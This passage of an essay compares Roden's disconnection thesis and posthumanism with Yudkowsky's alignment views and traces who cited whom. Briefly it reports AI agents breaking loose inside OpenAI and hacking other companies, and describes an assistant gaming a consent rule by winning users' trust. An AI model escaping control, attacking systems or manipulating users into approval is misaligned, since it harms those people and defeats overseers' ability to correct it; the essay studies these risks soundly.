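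His examples all involve one mind that controls everything. In a world of many different agents, one group's indifference to novelty need not empty the whole future. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher, likewise objects in *Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Bostrom treat the dangers of reward-maximizing machines as dangers of AI in general. He prefers to view intelligence as open-ended development in close contact with a changing environment. Our successors also would not be a random sample of possible minds. Roden's thinkers without language, for example, would descend from people and might keep much of what people care about.

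### Yudkowsky's position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's optimism was always conditional. In 2001 he wrote that the benefits of success and the harms of failure could both be arbitrarily large. By 2008 he considered failure the default. He expected researchers with "shallow insights" to build an AI whose values drifted as it improved itself, until it became intelligent enough to protect its values from any further change. A Friendly AI would need a guarantee that its values would survive a billion successive changes to itself, and testing could not provide one. Goertzel, who dealt with him in the early years, remembers him as more excited than frightened at first and later increasingly struck by how hard the problem was.

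*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky announced a "death with dignity" strategy for his institute in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but says governments could still prevent it. His 2025 book with Nate Soares includes the same condition, "anything remotely like current techniques", in the passage The Decoder quotes.

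In an August 2026 debate (text in gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". His opponent, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, indicated strong disagreement. Yudkowsky still holds that a good design could produce a good future, but he doesn't expect existing institutions to find such a design.

### The posthuman impasse

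Roden's 2013 paper, which doesn't mention Yudkowsky, begins by arguing that we ought to evaluate the posthumans we may be helping to create, because some posthuman worlds might be wonderful for us while others might quickly kill us all. Roden calls this evaluation *accounting*. But posthumans might think thoughts we can't follow and have experiences we can't imagine, so we might be unable to tell whether their lives were worth living. Roden thinks it would be irresponsible to consider only the effects of technology on humans and their modestly enhanced descendants, which he calls *discounting*, since the posthumans would result from what we did. The posthuman impasse is that accounting seems both obligatory and impossible.

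Neither Roden nor Yudkowsky expects our successors to have good values by default, and both warn against picturing them as improved humans. But Yudkowsky predicts that most unplanned successors would be worthless, while Roden makes no prediction.

Roden considers one way out of the impasse. Some theologians describe God only by saying what God is not, and a believer in a human essence could similarly evaluate each kind of posthuman by asking which essential human property it had lost. If humans are essentially moral persons, a posthuman that couldn't deliberate would have lost something of great moral importance. Roden rejects this "apophatic method" because it requires a human essence. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* similarly removes one value at a time and asks whether the result is worth having. But its argument requires only that we have certain values, so Roden's case against essences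 doesn't answer it.

### Economics 2.0

Roden takes his main example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. In the novel's Economics 2.0, software agents match supply and demand too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up. A log of bids and requests replaces the first-person point of view. The system pulverizes inhabited planets to make something more "productive", and enhanced humans are as redundant as ordinary ones.

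Roden agrees that this would be bad for humans and their enhanced offspring. But Stross can stipulate that Economics 2.0 is dreadful because he invented it, whereas people who faced the real thing might be unable to evaluate it fairly. Roden says we can't assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suggests that a swarm of mobile processors might have experiences without a self. Such a being might have no sense of a life that could go better or worse, and most of our ethical theories would barely apply to it.

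Yudkowsky would probably judge Economics 2.0 much more harshly, because it resembles his example of a mind that makes discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. If the agents felt nothing, he would presumably call their world worthless. If they had some impersonal kind of experience, he would want to know whether it contained anything besides endless trading. He could add that fairness is itself a human value, so someone who withholds judgment to be fair is still using a human standard.

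Roden can accept this and still say that our present judgments may be mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks so too, which is why he wanted a machine to extrapolate what people would think if they knew more. Roden instead expects to correct our judgments by learning more from posthumans themselves.

Some accounting is possible in either case. Even without understanding the software agents, we can know that destroying inhabited planets would be terrible for the inhabitants. We may not be able to tell whether the agents' existence has some value that would make up for this, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to accept the loss.

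### Creating posthumans in order to judge them

Roden's solution depends on *diachronic emergence*, a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process over time and nobody could have inferred it from the starting state without letting the process run. Roden thinks a disconnection from the Wide Human would probably be like this, because it would be unprecedented and many unrelated technologies might cause it. If he is right, nobody could predict the morally important features of a disconnection before it happened.

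We could therefore evaluate posthumans better once some existed. Since we have an interest in evaluating them, Roden concludes that we have an interest in helping to create them, or in becoming posthuman where this would make them easier to understand.

The obvious objection is that we should not create something so dangerous just to learn about it. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on anyone whose actions might cause widespread harm. Nobody could meet that burden for a disconnection, because its effects cannot be known in advance. Roden replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would forbid nearly all technological decisions, including decisions to give up a technology. We depend so heavily on machines that abandoning them might be equally disastrous.

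A more reasonable principle would require some evidence of harm before we took precautions. Roden thinks this evidence would appear only when a technology was already close to causing a disconnection. He compares our position to that of people in the nineteenth century, who could not have foreseen that the formal logic of Frege and Boole would lead to programming languages and change the world. We have to develop technologies far enough to find out which ones are dangerous. Roden therefore thinks that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

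A rule between the two principles Roden considers could be stricter about irreversible steps than reversible ones. It would allow most technologies but could still forbid a disconnection without evidence that that particular disconnection would be harmful.

### Would the evidence come too late?

Roden says we should evaluate posthumans so we can bring about good outcomes or at least avoid bad ones. Evidence helps with this only if it arrives while we can still act on it. A fully disconnected population could survive and reproduce without us, so we could not stop it by withdrawing our labor or cutting off the power. If Economics 2.0 were the first disconnection, people would discover how bad it was for them while it was dismantling their planets. Roden points out that after seeing one diachronically emergent event, we can predict others of the same type, but this would help us with the second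 disconnection only if people survived the first.

Roden's best reply is that a disconnection could be gradual or partial. It could take much longer than a human lifetime, and people who could think in both human and posthuman formats might explain each side to the other. Evidence might also appear when a technology was close to causing a disconnection. We might then learn a good deal from a few small, reversible changes at an acceptable risk.

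This is a reason to prefer slow, reversible routes to fast ones, including Vinge's intelligence explosion, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Roden draws. But even a slow change might become irreversible without anyone noticing, and Roden later conceded that he has no criterion for when a disconnection has happened. The people best placed to report on posthuman life would also be those the process had changed most. If they approved of the result, we would have to ask whether they had discovered its value or simply acquired new values.

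### Does a first case have to be unpredictable?

Roden also concludes too quickly that, because nobody has seen a disconnection, nobody could predict one. He says the only *sure* way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working model, and infers that we have no *reliable* grounds for thinking it feasible until it is well developed. But grounds can be reliable without being certain. Before physicists produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, they had good reason to expect one and had calculated roughly how large the reactor would have to be.

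Disconnections could have so many different causes that we can't predict what they would be like in general, just as we can't predict what inventions in general will do. But a particular disconnection, caused by a particular machine, might be much easier to foresee. Even if we can discover the outcome of a process only by running it, we may be able to run it first in a simulation or on a small scale. To show that a disconnection is unpredictable in principle, Roden would need an argument about how the process works, such as his argument about hyperplastic agents, which applies only to agents that alter themselves very freely.

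Researchers still don't know how to align the more powerful AI systems they expect to build. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is fairly positive about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he said he would probably pick the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, over that of a median human if he had to choose. He remains very worried about future models. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AIs will find the solution themselves during an intelligence explosion, which is close to the order of events that Yudkowsky fears.

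Some warnings have nevertheless come before any disconnection. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and started hacking other companies in July. These agents still depended on computers that people built and maintained. Roden could cite them as evidence that people got only by developing the technology. But they also show that we can learn about a machine's dangerous behavior without letting it become independent.

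In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) suggests a position between Roden's and Yudkowsky's. Spizzirri accepts that people must specify values for AI systems but objects to *closing* the specification, meaning that it no longer changes in response to the system's effects on the world. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. If the assistant later becomes good at winning people's trust, users may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant would still follow its rule, but the rule would no longer protect what its developers cared about.

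Yudkowsky's procedure is less vulnerable to this than a fixed list of rules, because it can rewrite itself. But it relies on a machine's model of what people would want, whereas Spizzirri wants values to keep developing through contact with actual people. Such contact would let us correct mistakes nobody had foreseen, as long as the system still depended on us enough for our objections to matter.

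## Who has cited whom

Roden and Yudkowsky both ask whether we could judge our successors before they exist, but they have seldom discussed each other's work in print. Roden borrowed ideas from Vinge and Omohundro and disputed one of Bostrom's essays. Alignment researchers seem to have made little use of Roden's work, although he wrote for transhumanist readers, spoke to futurists and contributed to the same book as Yudkowsky.

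### What Roden cites

Three of Roden's texts deal directly with the singularity or with self-modifying machines, and their reference lists are short enough to count.

| Text | Entries | Writers on AI or the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Roden's 2011 abstract | 5 | Vinge |
| Roden's "The Disconnection Thesis" | 24 | Vinge (an essay and a novel), Bostrom, Chalmers, the novelist Charles Stross |
| Roden's 2015 paper on hyperplastic agents | 5 | Omohundro |

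"The Disconnection Thesis" mostly cites works of philosophy, biology and social theory. Of the works on AI, Roden uses Vinge's essay most. He takes from it his opening definition of the singularity and the suggestion that closely linked posthuman minds might have no sense of a lasting self. He also mentions Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in a footnote on how research into posthumans might one day become possible. In the novel, "applied theologians" study godlike posthumans from observatories at the edge of the Milky Way.

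The chapter cites Bostrom only once, for his definition of a posthuman. From this chapter alone, a reader would take him for an advocate of human enhancement and not know that he worried about machines.

Roden could hardly have discussed the orthogonality thesis in the chapter, because Bostrom's paper on it came out in May 2012. Roden had published his abstract in July 2011, and the latest date in the chapter's reference list is September 2011. Timing doesn't explain why he left the thesis out of his 2015 paper, which is about whether a self-modifying agent could describe its own aims.

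The idea behind the 2015 paper dates from 2013 or earlier. Roden's CV lists four essays from 2013 in *Humanity Plus Magazine*, including "A Manifesto of Speculative Posthumanism" and, in December, "Posthuman Hyperplasticity: Smearing Omohundro's Basic AI Drives". The magazine belongs to Humanity+, a transhumanist organization that Bostrom helped to found, so its readers were likely to know Omohundro's original argument.

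Roden's idea of hyperplasticity began with Omohundro's paper on the goals of AI, but when Roden explains the idea later, in 2018, he does not mention Omohundro. He refers readers to his own earlier work and compares the hyperplastic agent to the shapeless monsters of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The notes around this passage cite the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, the theorist Manuel DeLanda and the novelist R. Scott Bakker.

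These lists include the works Roden thought he needed for particular arguments, not everything he had read. They also leave out *Posthuman Life*, his 220-page book, which has its own bibliography. Roden may cite Yudkowsky there even though he doesn't in the papers.

### The book they shared

Both men published in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. (Its copyright date is 2012, but Roden's preprint gave 2013.) The editors, a computer scientist and three philosophers, asked researchers in several fields fifteen questions, including how different we should expect our "transhuman and posthuman descendants" to be from us.

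Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, contributed at least three chapters. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion was likely. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm asked what it would mean for a machine to be friendly to humans, and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. Yudkowsky wrote on Friendly AI. Omohundro contributed a chapter on ensuring that AIs have human-friendly values. Bostrom did not contribute, though the editors cite work he had not yet published.

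These chapters are all in the first two parts of the book, which deal with artificial superintelligence. The editors put Roden in the third part, "A Singularity of Posthuman Superintelligence", and introduced that part with the transhumanist hope that enhanced humans will conquer aging, death and disease. The placement is awkward, since his definition requires neither superintelligence nor improvement. In their summary of his chapter, the editors nevertheless describe him as worrying about what will happen to humanity's moral heritage once superintelligent minds emerge.

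In the book, twenty-one short commentaries follow seventeen of the nineteen main chapters, and several are by people who disagree with the chapter they discuss. Robin Hanson responds to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and the philosopher Colin Allen responds to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky responds to Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, who question whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Vinge comments on three chapters, all by skeptics.

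Roden's chapter has no commentary. The only other main chapter without one is by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who argue that humanlike minds occupy a very small part of the space of possible minds and that a superintelligence might have goals we couldn't understand. Theirs is probably the closest chapter to Roden's unbounded posthumanism, but his reference list doesn't include it or any other chapter in the collection, perhaps because the contributors were writing at the same time.

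*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, cites the collection containing Roden's chapter as part of the earlier literature. Because the citation is to the whole collection, it doesn't show whether Brundage found Roden's chapter useful, but it does make it less likely that alignment researchers overlooked Roden simply because he had published somewhere obscure.

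### Danaher and the London Futurists

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, was well placed to connect the two literatures. His blog analyses other people's arguments step by step. In April 2012 he covered Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and added a third that he thought Bostrom had left implicit. By the end of July 2014 he had written four posts in a series on *Superintelligence*.

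Danaher also admired Roden. In his endorsement of *Posthuman Life*, he wrote, "I am not sure that I have ever read anything quite like it." In 2015 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies ran a post in which he used the book to distinguish Roden's view from humanism, transhumanism and critical posthumanism. Critical posthumanism, which is common in the humanities, denies that a human being is a single, rational, self-governing entity separate from the world.

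Danaher's account of these terms mentioned neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. For transhumanism he relied on the philosopher David Pearce, who summed up its aims as super-longevity, super-intelligence and super well-being. So although Danaher knew Bostrom's arguments about AI in detail, here he presented Roden as part of the debate about human enhancement. He said he hoped to cover the "meatier elements" of the book later.

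Roden also spoke in person to a similar audience of people interested in the future of AI. On October 25, 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out, he discussed his own new book at a meeting of London Futurists. The Open University's *How human will posthumans be?* (2014) places the talk at Birkbeck College, while Roden's CV places it at University College London. The day before, the Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?* (2014) announced it to followers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the singularity famous. Roden also lists a keynote at *Beyond AI*, a 2012 conference in Pilsen, and a place on the philosophy panel of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

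### Who cites Roden, and who might have

Most of the readers who took up *Posthuman Life* came to it from debates about human nature. *The King of Weird Futures*, a blog review, contrasts Roden with the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wanted to keep humanity essentially as it is. The reviewer finds it incredible that anyone could keep it that way for thousands of years, and values Roden for arguing for the strange and unexpected. *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018) recommends the book in a footnote as an alternative critique of transhumanism's hubris. The surrounding notes cite critical posthumanists and philosophers of matter, not AI researchers.

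Many of the best-known alignment texts were published too early to cite Roden's relevant work. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and *Value is Fragile* between 2001 and 2009, before Roden set out his response to Hayles and Clark in 2010. Bostrom's 2012 paper came out before "The Disconnection Thesis" was in print.

Later work had more opportunity to cite Roden, but a search of the preprint server arXiv for his name, *Posthuman Life* and the disconnection thesis, together with AI alignment, found eight papers, none of which named him in the passages that matched. The search could easily have missed a footnote, and it didn't cover books or forums such as LessWrong, where much alignment writing first appears. The result suggests that Roden isn't a standard reference in the field, but it doesn't rule out that someone in the field has discussed him.

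One of the eight papers, *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), is more informative because it discusses posthumanism directly. The paper is about the moral standing of AI systems, and for its account of posthumanism it turns to three critical posthumanists:

- Rosi Braidotti, who holds that a subject comes into being through its relations with humans, nonhumans and machines
- Katherine Hayles, who finds nonconscious cognition in both living things and technical systems
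- Donna Haraway, whose figure of the cyborg presents the boundary between human and machine as something that was always porous

Roden is fairly close to this group. Braidotti co-edited the 2017 book that contains his chapter on Robert Brandom. He shares the group's view of people and their tools, but asks what would happen if part of the system broke away. That question seems at least as relevant to alignment as the idea of a porous boundary, but a researcher who looks up "posthumanism" will usually find the latter first.

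Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Google, does not cite Roden in two papers on a problem close to Roden's. This omission is more surprising, because Shanahan had read work in both literatures. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he considers AI agents so strange that our language of consciousness might have to change, or might not apply to them at all. He argues that a chatbot can play many possible characters at once with no stable self underneath. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he develops this idea using Derrida and Thomas Metzinger's *Being No One*, the source of Roden's example of a swarm with experiences but no self. Both papers also cite a LessWrong post, "Simulators".

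In the 2024 paper, Shanahan holds that there is nothing more to learn about such beings than what their behavior and mechanisms can publicly reveal. This is close to the view that an agent must be recognizable as one, which Roden attributes to Charybdis and resists.

### Possible reasons for the lack of contact

The two sides' different publication venues may explain this pattern, though any explanation is an inference. Bostrom's orthogonality paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal about AI and philosophy, and much of Yudkowsky's work appeared online. Roden's later articles are in journals such as *Performance Philosophy* and *Identities*, and his two most recent books are from a small experimental press. This may explain why few alignment researchers have encountered his recent work, but it explains less about the years from 2012 to 2015, when he and Yudkowsky appeared in the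 same book and he wrote for a transhumanist magazine. The journal that published his 2010 article also published Goertzel's critique of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2015.

Roden's sources may also have put people off. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Derrida, and readers of the 2018 paper have to follow an analogy between posthumans and Derrida's theory of meaning. But the hyperplasticity paper doesn't discuss Derrida. It is a few pages long, relies mainly on Donald Davidson, an analytic philosopher like Bostrom, and begins from an idea well known in AI safety. If style were the main obstacle, this paper should have found readers among alignment researchers.

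They may also have felt they already knew his main point, since Yudkowsky, and later Yampolskiy and Fox, had warned against expecting AIs to resemble us. Roden's more distinctive claim is that an agent might have no goals we could state. That claim is harder to use, because much of the work on alignment is about how to make a machine's goals good, which assumes that it has goals.

The most likely reason is that Roden doesn't propose a way to build or test a safe machine, so a researcher trying to do either would find little in his work to use.
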